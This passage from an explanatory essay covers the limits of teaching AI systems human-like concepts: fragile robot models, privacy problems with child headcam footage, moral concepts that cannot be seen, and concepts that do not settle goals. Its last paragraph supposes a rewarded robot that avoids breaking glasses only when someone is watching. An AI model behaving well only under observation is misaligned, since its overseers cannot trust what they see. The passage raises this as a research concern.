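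A good representation also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested robot models that take both images and instructions. Modest changes to things like the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%. Training on more varied views might help the models handle changes in viewpoint. But the models also tended to ignore their instructions completely, and better visual concepts would not fix that.

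### Limits of learning concepts from a camera

The small amount of footage is an obvious limit, and recording much more would take years and many more families.

Privacy makes it harder to train on recordings of a child's visual experience. A camera worn on the child's head records siblings and visitors as well as the child, who is too young to consent. A family may later withdraw a recording, but its influence is difficult to remove from a model already trained on it. Access to existing collections is restricted, so a company building a home robot would probably have to make its own recordings. Similarity judgments about photographs of objects raise far fewer of these problems.

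Many important concepts aren't visible. A video of two children sharing a cake shows who got the bigger piece, but not whether someone had promised it to that child. Rane and colleagues point out that even people with similar experiences often mean different things by "love" or "democracy", and have to talk to find out. Language and conversation are therefore likely to help AI models learn moral concepts more than any choice of visual input. Wynn and colleagues' results fit this, since their programs learned about values from text. But the ratings in that study came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so a system trained to match them could be wrong about what other people value.

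Human-like grouping hurts performance on some tasks. An edible mushroom and its poisonous lookalike seem very similar to most people, but a robot that sorts mushrooms must tell them apart. Sucholutsky and Griffiths cite protein folding and drug design as fields where a model should match the underlying physical laws instead of human intuitions. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions that a technical system may do better without.

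Finally, none of the four methods sets a system's goals, so a system that shares our concepts may still pursue different goals from ours. Developers often shape goals by rewarding behaviour that people prefer, but Rane and colleagues note that we don't know how this training affects a system's concepts. A robot rewarded for leaving glasses intact might learn to aim for intact glasses, or only to avoid breaking them when someone is watching.
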